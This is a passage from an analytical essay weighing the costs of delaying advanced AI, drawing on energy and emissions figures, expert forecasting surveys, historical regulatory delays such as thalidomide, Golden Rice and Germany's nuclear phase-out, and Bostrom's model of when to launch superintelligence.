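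The main obstacles for solar and wind are now grids, permits and money. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of IEA slides, shows that transformers, grid connections and new lines take years to get. Finance matters most in poor countries. Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar sites but received less than 2% of clean-energy investment in 2023. Nearly all the cost of a solar farm comes at the start, so its electricity costs about 80% more if investors require a return of 12% a year over 25 years instead of 5%. Stern and colleagues hope that AI will lower the returns investors require by judging risks better. This might help where investors lack data, but not where they correctly fear a war or a utility that doesn't pay.

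In an IEA survey, energy companies most often named a lack of digital skills as the greatest barrier to using AI. Only about 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart meters, which record the detailed data that AI tools need. Many regulated utilities also earn a fixed return on what they build, so a new power line brings them more profit than software that makes the line unnecessary. Regulators could change that rule this year without new technology.

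Invention matters more for steel, cement, aviation and long-term storage. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed for net zero by 2050 depend on technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage, but the IEA had already lowered that share to about 35% in 2023. Advanced AI could help most with these technologies, including through fusion and new materials. Even cheap fusion would not make electricity nearly free, because power plants account for only a little over half of the average American electricity price, and most of the rest pays for the grid. If fusion halved the cost of generation, bills would fall by somewhat more than a quarter.

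### What a delay would cost

Most of the savings described here would still be possible if training of more capable AI were paused. The IEA notes that many of the tools on sale use older kinds of machine learning, and that specialised models typically need a tiny fraction of the computing power of frontier models. Advanced AI could still speed up adoption, most obviously by doing the work of the digital experts energy companies can't find. It could also draft permit applications and design equipment, though voters and courts would still influence what gets built.

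Delaying advanced AI by a year would add an estimated 0.017°C of warming at most. This upper limit assumes that advanced AI would eventually end all energy-related emissions and that nothing else would, so the delay would add a full year's emissions, about 38 billion tonnes of CO2. The UN climate panel's best estimate is that each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If the delay only postpones a saving of 1.4 billion tonnes a year, it adds 0.0006°C. The true figure is probably well below the upper limit, because solar power, batteries and electric cars will have removed part of the emissions before advanced AI could. Slower AI would also need less electricity. The difference in data centres' electricity use in 2035 between the IEA's fastest and slowest cases corresponds to roughly 200 million tonnes of CO2.

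Air pollution could matter more than warming to people alive now. A 2023 study in the medical journal *BMJ* estimated that outdoor pollution from fossil fuels kills about 5 million people a year. Electric cars, solar panels and wind turbines can already replace much of the coal and oil responsible, so preventing most of these deaths depends on how fast countries build them. If advanced AI were instead the only way to end this pollution, delaying AI by a year would eventually cause millions of deaths.

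## What forecasters and the public expect

Most of the people who predict the largest benefits from AI run AI companies. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, has regularly surveyed a broader group on similar questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The institute also surveys the American public and about 60 "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests.

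### Health, growth and happiness

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the panel's June and July 2026 forecasts of AI's benefits. Panelists answered separately for scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, whether or not anyone uses it.

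In the slow scenario, AI reviews scientific papers as well as a capable PhD student but rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert a day, and robots in some modern homes can load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI finishes years of research in days, weeks or months and can produce cures tailored to one patient's cancer. No freelance programmer can outperform it, and a robot can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

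Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. If rapid progress came a year late and everything else stayed the same, about 1.15 million more people would die of these diseases by the end of 2050. But the forecast is weak evidence about new cures, because doctors can already cure most tuberculosis and control HIV, and many panelists blamed poverty and weak health systems for the remaining deaths. A question about cancer or Alzheimer's disease would have been a better test of Amodei's predictions.

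American life expectancy is now 79 years. The median expert expects it to reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. An adult's chance of dying within a year roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so raising life expectancy by 16 years, to 95, would require cutting death rates at every adult age by about three quarters. Even 95 is far below the lifespan of 150 that Amodei thinks possible within a decade of powerful AI. If the ten-year gap between the scenarios grew steadily from 2030 to 2100, a year's delay would lower life expectancy at any given date by about seven weeks.

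If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050, more than double their recent 2%, and poorer economies to grow by about 6%, up from 4.4% in 2025. Some panelists feared that robots would bring factories back to rich countries and hurt poor countries' exports, a danger Korinek and Stiglitz also described. The uncertainty is wide, with the median expert giving a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10% in rich economies and at least 11% in poorer ones. Even 11% is only slightly more than half of Amodei's 20% goal.

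The panel expects almost no change in happiness. Gallup asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible), and the average was 5.44 in 2025. Most median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, and none is above 6.1, whatever happens to AI. Panelists pointed out that the average had barely moved through a financial crisis and a pandemic. Some expected the gains to go to a few people, or feared a loss of purpose. But the average doesn't count extra years of life, so it would stay the same if people lived ten years longer at the same rating, even though they would be better off.

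Panelists also predicted how much money, on average, American chatbot users would want in return for giving up AI for a month. The median forecast was about $450 for 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of heavy users raises these averages a lot. A pause in training would delay only the increase, since users would still have existing models.

All these forecasts are medians, which can hide a small chance of disaster. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone could still give a median forecast of 95 years for life expectancy. The panel considered such catastrophes separately in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

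### How likely is rapid progress?

In 2025 the average expert gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%. Murphy and colleagues present these figures as probabilities, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. A panelist could therefore answer 23% for "rapid" while being sure that most of the panel would not choose it.

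The same critic thought even the slow scenario assumed too much progress. But in mathematics, at least, AI has already passed that scenario, four years early. So the slow forecasts are a doubtful guide to what would happen if AI development slowed down now.

The panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later than the AI companies do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that does nearly all non-physical work better than 90% of professionals, at no more than five times the cost. If AGI comes, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065.

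### Capable AI, ordinary growth

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about the American economy in more detail. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI company employees, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of the experts they invited finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, though correcting for this changed the results little.

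The table gives median forecasts of yearly growth, with the two AI groups combined. For the range in the last column, each group's typical member gave a 10% chance that growth would be lower and a 10% chance that it would be higher.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
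| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists do expect AI to improve. On average, they gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, though only a 14% chance of rapid progress. The 2.5% forecast is a little optimistic, since governments and banks mostly forecast about 2% for the next few years and less after that.

The economists' most common reason for expecting so little extra growth was that new technology spreads slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, lower immigration, and shortages of power and chips. Some thought that if progress were rapid, unrest or a mass exit from work could reduce growth. The economists expected that, if progress were rapid, the share of adults working or looking for work would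 fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall. Weak links, which Jones uses to explain slow growth, would also limit growth.

These are good reasons to expect a delay of some years, but less convincing reasons to expect growth of only 3.5% two decades after machines can do most mental and physical work as cheaply as people. AI in the rapid scenario could do much of the work needed to adopt it, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them. Growth would probably be that low only if laws, customs or shortages kept most of that AI out of use until 2050. The AI experts' forecast of 5.3% seems more consistent with the scenario, though nobody has data on such an economy.

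If the faster growth started a year late, the American economy would be about 1% smaller in 2050 on the economists' figures, a loss of roughly $500 billion, and a little over 2% smaller on the AI experts' figures.

Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed about 2050 mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differed over how fast AI would improve.

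### The forecasters' record

In August and September 2025, 277 of the panel's experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more.

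AI solved a Millennium Prize problem within about a year. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal system proved that the equations for fluid flow can break down, which settled a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

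One surprise doesn't show that forecasters forecast badly, because events with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten. Some panelists also gave low odds for the early dates because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. But forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checks predictions that 169 experts and superforecasters made in 2022. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

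The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while they had predicted $3.50 to $4.50. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes a partly similar pattern in another contest. Forecasters underestimated AI's test scores but slightly overestimated economic indicators, although the second error could be due to chance.

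A forecast of cures or income combines a guess about what AI will be able to do with a guess about what would follow. The proofs of the Millennium problems are evidence about the first guess, so they don't justify raising every forecast of AI's benefits. They should reduce doubts about AI drug discovery that rested on the belief that AI lacked original ideas, which several panelists had given as their reason for low odds in mathematics, but they have almost no bearing on doubts that rested on trials taking years.

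The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a median forecast of 2.5% income growth for the late 2040s. If they became certain of rapid AI progress, that forecast would rise to 3.5%, still far below the 30% growth that some people expect.

### What the public thinks

In the institute's spring 2026 survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters. About half of the public thought AI would make people better at solving problems. Two thirds thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships, and the experts agreed.

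The institute's public sample came largely from people who had taken an active part in earlier research, and they may be unusually favorable to AI. When the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults a similar question in August 2024, only 17% expected a positive effect over 20 years. More of them, 44%, expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care. Only 23% expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs, and 64% expected fewer jobs. In June 2025 Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned or more excited. Half said more concerned and 10% said more excited, while most of the rest felt both equally.

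Attitudes differ widely between countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country as a whole, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Most Americans who take a side on the pace of AI development want caution. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up.

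Neither question mentioned what people would lose by waiting. Gallup's set "safety" against speed alone, and many people would presumably choose safety over speed in almost anything. A better question would, for example, describe slower development as delaying new cancer treatments by two years and lowering the risk of a catastrophe by a stated amount. People might still favour caution, but their answers would show how much delay they would accept and for what. That matters to anyone who thinks a decision to slow development needs the public's consent.

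### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

Nobody can yet score forecasts for 2050 or 2100. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions had no clear relation to their views about long-term risks, so a good short-term record may not show whose long-term hopes to trust either. Some questions will never have an independent answer. For example, the institute plans to settle which AI scenario came true by asking the panel at the end of 2030.

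Drug sales should provide an earlier and more objective test. The panel's median expert predicted that drugs discovered with AI would account for 5% of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040. The superforecasters predicted 45% for 2040. Only drugs that depended on AI from after 2022 count, which probably excludes zasocitinib. A drug discovered in 2023 would have to reach the market within seven years to count in 2030. Testing alone usually takes more than ten, so the 5% looks too high. If sales exceed it anyway, the forecasters will have underestimated AI again, this time in a field where progress depends on patients and regulators.

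## What past delays of other technologies cost and saved

Researchers have estimated the lives or money lost to several past delays. Some of these delays clearly did harm, but every estimate depends on a guess about what would have happened without the delay, and some of the guesses are poor.

### New drugs after 1962

Before 1962 an American drug company only had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to block it. A law passed that year also required proof that the drug worked, removed the deadline and gave the FDA control over testing in patients. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that 41.5 drugs with a new chemical formula reached the market per year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 per year from 1963 to 1970.

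To estimate how much of this fall the law caused, Peltzman fitted a model to 15 years of earlier data, mainly on the number of prescriptions sold. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he blamed the law for the entire fall. He then weighed the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs against the value of the good drugs they never got. He found that, on balance, the law cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on drugs would. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, puts the loss at $300 million to $400 million a year.

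The law probably doesn't explain the entire fall, because drug research was also slowing in Britain, which did not yet have such a law. Henry Grabowski and his colleagues estimated in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell during the 1960s to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, the law doubled the cost of a new drug and something else caused the rest of the decline.

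Peltzman's main method also assumes that doctors and patients notice when a drug doesn't work. This is hard without a trial, since many patients recover anyway. When the FDA reviewed drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman repeated his calculation with experts' ratings of the drugs and still found a net loss, but his article leaves out any effect of the law on safety.

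American patients probably lost some good drugs and waited longer for others, a problem that critics of the FDA called the "drug lag". Peltzman's figures are not enough to work out how many died as a result. Dropping the requirement today would also do harm, because companies could sell some of the many drugs that Phase 2 trials now show to be useless.

In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan found that when the FDA made it easier to sell generic drugs, especially after 2016, patients gained more from lower prices than they lost from weaker incentives to invent new drugs. This supports Peltzman's view that drug rules can do patients more harm than good, though it concerns copies of old drugs rather than delays to new ones.

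### COVID-19 vaccines

Mulligan also found that accelerating the approval of COVID vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Some people think approval could have come months earlier. Moderna had designed its vaccine by mid-January 2020, but the large trials began only in late July. Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November and received it on 11 December.

Those three weeks are the easiest part to criticise, because Britain authorised the same vaccine nine days before the United States. Saving months would have required challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then infect them instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Supporters proposed this in March 2020, but researchers first had to prepare the virus and find a safe dose, and Britain's first COVID challenge study did not begin until 2021. Researchers would also have learned little from a trial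 in healthy young adults about protection for the elderly or about rare side effects.

Oliver Watson and his colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, an average of 1.2 million a month. Approving them a month earlier would have saved that many more lives only if factories and clinics had also been ready a month earlier. The United States gave only about 3 million of the 20 million doses it had planned to give by the end of 2020. Earlier approval would at first have helped a few million people, including nursing-home residents, who were in the most danger. Thousands of people may well have died because of the three weeks of review, but probably not hundreds of thousands.

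Approving a vaccine in the spring would also have meant choosing one before anyone knew which worked. CureVac's vaccine used mRNA, as Pfizer's and Moderna's did, but it prevented only about 48% of cases in its main trial, and the company abandoned it. The FDA quickly authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for emergency use against COVID in March 2020, but revoked the authorisation in June, when evidence suggested that the drug didn't help.

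### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of going blind. Scientists announced a prototype in 2000, but no country allowed farmers to grow the rice commercially until the Philippines did in 2021.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million life years because Golden Rice was delayed by ten years. They started from a study which found that India loses 2.3 million years of healthy life annually to illness, blindness and death from vitamin A deficiency. Under that study's pessimistic forecast, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of those years annually, or 9%. Over ten years that comes to 2.04 million, or 1.42 million after discounting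 at 3%.

They also calculated how much harm the Indian government must have feared for the delay to make sense. Waiting can be reasonable if the harm would be irreversible and better information is on its way. In their model, a government should wait only if the feared harm is larger than this fraction of the rice's net benefit:

(r + (1 − q)h) / (r + h)

Here r is the discount rate (3%), h is the yearly chance that someone settles the question (10%), and q is the probability that the fears prove unfounded (50%). The fraction is 61%, or $1.7 billion. Wesseler and Zilberman cite reviews that found no evidence of genetically modified crops harming human health, so a fear that large is hard to justify.

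The estimate of lost life years is much shakier, because it assumes that the rice was ready in 2002. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover call this idea "silly" in The Conversation's *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe*. The prototype had far too little beta carotene, and a better version appeared only in 2005. Breeders then found that the added genes had disrupted other genes and lowered yields, so they switched to a different version, which did not grow adequately in field trials until 2017. Wesseler and Zilberman's method gives less than half the loss if the rice could have been ready in 2007, and no loss for the ten years they covered if it could not have been ready before 2012.

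Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that the date came from experienced breeders' expectations and that regulation had slowed the science. Regulators approve each insertion of genes separately. Testing several versions at once would have been faster, but the rules made it very expensive, so breeders tested them one after another. This is a good explanation for the years lost to poor yields, but not for the lack of beta carotene in the prototype.

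Stone and Glover also doubt that Golden Rice would help the children who most need it, because the body needs fat to absorb beta carotene and these children eat little fat. Farmers would not necessarily plant it either. Meanwhile, the Philippines has halved its rate of childhood vitamin A deficiency with ordinary nutrition programmes. Washington University's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* reports that Stone and Glover found little evidence that activists had caused the delay.

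Opponents have since won in court. In April 2024 a Philippine appeal court revoked the 2021 planting permit, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about environmental effects. The ruling was still in force in December 2025, while the Supreme Court reviewed it, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). No new crop could meet that standard if judges took it literally. Yet the country has since approved another genetically modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026).

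### Germany's nuclear closures

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany took eight of its 17 reactors offline for testing. By May the government had decided to close those eight permanently and the rest by 2022, although it had earlier planned to run the newest ones into the 2030s. This was an early retirement rather than a delay, but it is comparable because Germany gave up a useful technology to avoid a rare disaster.

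In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) used hourly data from 2010 to 2017 to predict how much each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that the closures removed 53 TWh of nuclear electricity a year, and that coal plants and imports replaced most of it. From the plants' reported emissions, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, including the $8.7 billion value they placed on those deaths.

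The number of deaths is uncertain. When Jarvis and colleagues instead used measurements from pollution monitors near the plants, their estimate of the cost of the deaths fell to $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. The version they published in 2022 gives a total cost of €3 billion to €8 billion. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths altogether, or about 480 a year if that total covers 2011 to 2023.

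Even if the low estimates are right, the cost of closing the reactors is hard to justify by the risk of an accident. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost Japan $330 billion to $750 billion. The world's reactors have had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, the ten reactors Germany had closed by 2017 would have an accident about once every thousand years, so closing them avoided an expected loss of at most $750 million a year, well below even €3 billion. Of the cost estimates, Germany's is the most convincing, because the reactors already worked and Germans were already using the electricity.

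### Delays that prevented harm

The most famous successful delay was of thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better safety data. By the time the German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961, it had caused severe malformations in about 10,000 children worldwide, perhaps half of them in West Germany. The United States had 17 known cases, some from samples that the American company had given to doctors. The country had more than 4 million births a year, so a year of sales would have harmed around 5,000 children if the rate of harm had matched West Germany's average. Patients lost almost nothing by waiting, because doctors had other sedatives.

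Thalidomide helped get the 1962 law passed, but it is poor evidence for that law. As Peltzman points out, the FDA had kept the drug off the market under the old rules, which already required proof of safety. The delay also worked partly because other countries used the drug first. Kelsey had asked about nerve damage and the lack of data on pregnancy, but doctors in Germany and Australia discovered the malformations in their own patients.

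The delay to leaded petrol was too short. Companies began adding lead to American petrol in 1923 to make engines run smoothly, and several workers who made the additive died the next year. Sales stopped in 1925 while a government committee examined about 250 men, including drivers and garage workers. It found no good reason for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. A study of men over a few months could not have detected slight damage to children's brains over many years. In 2022 Michael McFarland and his colleagues estimated that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. The exact number depends on how blood lead affects test scores, but few scientists doubt the harm. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

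Biologists paused their own work in July 1974, when Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that could infect people. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

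The pause was probably a small burden, since it lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. The rules that followed were a bigger one. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a military laboratory in England because it had no laboratory secure enough at home. Regulators relaxed the rules as experience showed that most of the experiments were safe. No known epidemic has come from this kind of work, but that doesn't show whether the precautions prevented one or were unnecessary.

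### Which victims people notice

Drug regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because an FDA official who approves a dangerous drug can expect a public inquiry, while one who delays a good drug is rarely criticised for it. The children harmed by thalidomide could be identified, but when a drug arrives two years late, usually nobody knows which patients it would have saved. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s, complained that Congress had never investigated a failure to approve a drug but had held countless hearings to criticise approvals.

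The bias can also work the other way. AIDS patients in the 1980s knew which drugs they were waiting for, and the FDA announced faster procedures after they protested outside its headquarters in 1988. People harmed by a product can be just as hard to identify. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that the painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004, may have caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Heart disease is so common that most of those patients will never know whether the drug caused theirs, whereas doctors noticed the harm from thalidomide because the malformations were so rare. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that deaths from air pollution in Germany may have been less noticeable than the danger of a nuclear accident. A 2015 survey found that 81% of Germans supported closing the nuclear plants.

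A second bias exaggerates the cost of delay. Researchers mostly study delays to products that turned out well, or that they expect to turn out well, and assume that people would have used them widely. They rarely calculate how many lives an earlier launch of a failed product, such as CureVac's COVID-19 vaccine, would have saved.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The victims of a delay in advanced AI would be even harder to identify than those of a late drug. A woman who dies of cancer in 2040 will not know whether AI would have cured her if it had arrived in 2035 instead of 2036, so voters and officials could easily give too little weight to such deaths. But estimates of those deaths, like the Golden Rice estimate, assume that the technology would be ready by a certain date, that it would work, and that it would reach the people who need it. Nobody has yet established any of this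 for the cures Amodei describes.

The cases also suggest that a pause should have a clear purpose and a way to end. The biologists named the experiments they were worried about and met within months to agree on rules. Germany's testing period became a permanent closure in about two months. The leaded petrol study ended on time but could not detect the danger, and a pause in AI training would achieve little if researchers spent it on tests with the same flaw. An AI pause would also be harder to organise than the one in 1974, when the researchers mostly knew each other and had no large businesses to protect.

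The comparison with past technologies fails for the worst outcome of advanced AI. Companies could withdraw thalidomide and Vioxx, and governments could ban leaded petrol, which prevented further harm even though it couldn't undo the harm already done. After an AI catastrophe, nobody might be able to withdraw the system. Waiting for other countries to try it first, as the United States did with thalidomide, would not protect a cautious country if the first serious failure could kill people everywhere. The German calculation was possible because reactors have a long operating record and even their worst accidents are limited in size. Advanced AI has no such record, so models that treat its risk as irreversible have to be based on a guess.

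## Calculations of the best time to launch superintelligence

In the simplest calculation, each day of delay in launching superintelligence results in about 170,000 deaths. The investor Marc Andreessen reasoned similarly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths and that deaths a blocked AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

Counting the people who die during a delay leaves out those who could die because of an early launch. Roughly 63 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, or about 0.76%, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill everyone. A year's delay therefore saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.76 percentage points. Launching with a 5% risk of catastrophe would mean an expected 415 million deaths, about as many as now occur in six and a half years. Andreessen calls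 deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder if AI was held back, and by that standard deaths caused by launching too early would be murder too.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts years of life instead of deaths. He takes the person-affecting view, which considers only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. He leaves the impersonal view, which also includes possible future people, for later work.

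Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that some critics have made. Without surgery, the patient's chance of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation could kill the patient at once or give them many more years in better health. A better surgeon may become available later, but the patient may not live that long.

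Bostrom is right that everyone now alive will die if nothing changes. But the patient in his comparison has only months to live, while the average person has about 40 years. Humanity is more like a 35-year-old woman who knows that her disease will probably kill her at 75. She has good reason to wait while the surgeons practise, but not for 40 years.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years and never launching gives 40. Launching is better if:

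x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The 97% comes almost entirely from the assumption that superintelligence would stop ageing. If it only raised remaining life from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. If each year after the launch were also twice as good as a year now, the limit would rise to 67% with 60 years left and 98.6% with 1,400.

Even someone who accepts all of this has no reason to launch at a 97% risk if waiting would make the launch safer. Bostrom therefore goes on to model the best time to launch.

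### When to stop waiting

Suppose a person's mortality hazard, the probability of dying in a given year, is m0 before the launch and m1 after a successful one. The catastrophe risk is P, and safety research lowers it at a rate r. The best moment to launch comes when the benefit of waiting slightly longer equals the cost:

r × P + m1 = m0 × (1 − P)

The left side is the yearly benefit of waiting, measured in long lives of 1,400 years. The launch becomes safer by r × P, and the person also enjoys another year of ordinary life, which is worth m1, or 1/1,400 of a long life. The right side is the cost. With probability m0 the person dies during the year and misses the launch, which would have gone well with probability 1 − P. Solving for P gives the stopping rule:

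P = (m0 − m1) / (r + m0)

It is best to wait until the risk falls to this threshold and then launch. Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40 and m1 at 1/1,400. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far.

The waits below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the thresholds follow from the rule.

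| Yearly fall in risk | Threshold | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

One of Bostrom's published figures looks like a copying error. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, his table gives 14.3 years, the same as for 80%, but his formula gives about 31.

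The best wait is short when safety improves very fast, because the risk is soon low. It can also be short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting lowers the risk so little that people do better to launch despite the danger while they are still alive. With safety progress of 1% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance that everyone dies is still 69%.

In an online comment on the paper, a reader who recalculated the model objects to results such as a best launch date when the risk is still 32%. In that case the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, so a few more decades would bring it close to zero. The reader also suspects that the wait would never end, because people who repeated the calculation each year would always find that they should wait another three years. This is mistaken as long as safety keeps improving, because a year later the risk is lower and the remaining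 wait is a year shorter.

The first objection is stronger, because waiting too long reduces expected life surprisingly little in this model. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching after 9.4 years gives people an expected 910 more years of life, and launching after 20 years gives them about 813. The longer wait reduces expected life by 11% but cuts the risk of catastrophe from 19% to 6%. Anyone who cares even moderately about what happens after today's people are gone might well prefer the later date.

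### How many people die while waiting

The death rate Bostrom assumes is too high for short delays. He chose a constant 1/40 a year, or 2.5%, because it gives an average of 40 more years of life. But real death rates start low and climb with age. In his model, 22% of the people alive today would die in the next ten years, compared with about 8% at today's death rates.

Bostrom doesn't use the current rate of 0.76%, but it is easy to put into his formula. The table compares the results for the two rates when the risk of catastrophe starts at 50%.

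| Yearly fall in risk | Threshold at 2.5% | Wait at 2.5% | Threshold at 0.76% | Wait at 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | 39% | 25 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 6% | 20 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 1.0% | 5.7 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 0.3% | 2.2 years |

With safety progress of 10% a year, the lower death rate doubles the wait and cuts the acceptable risk by two thirds. For a starting risk of 20%, the wait grows even more, from 8 months to 11 years.

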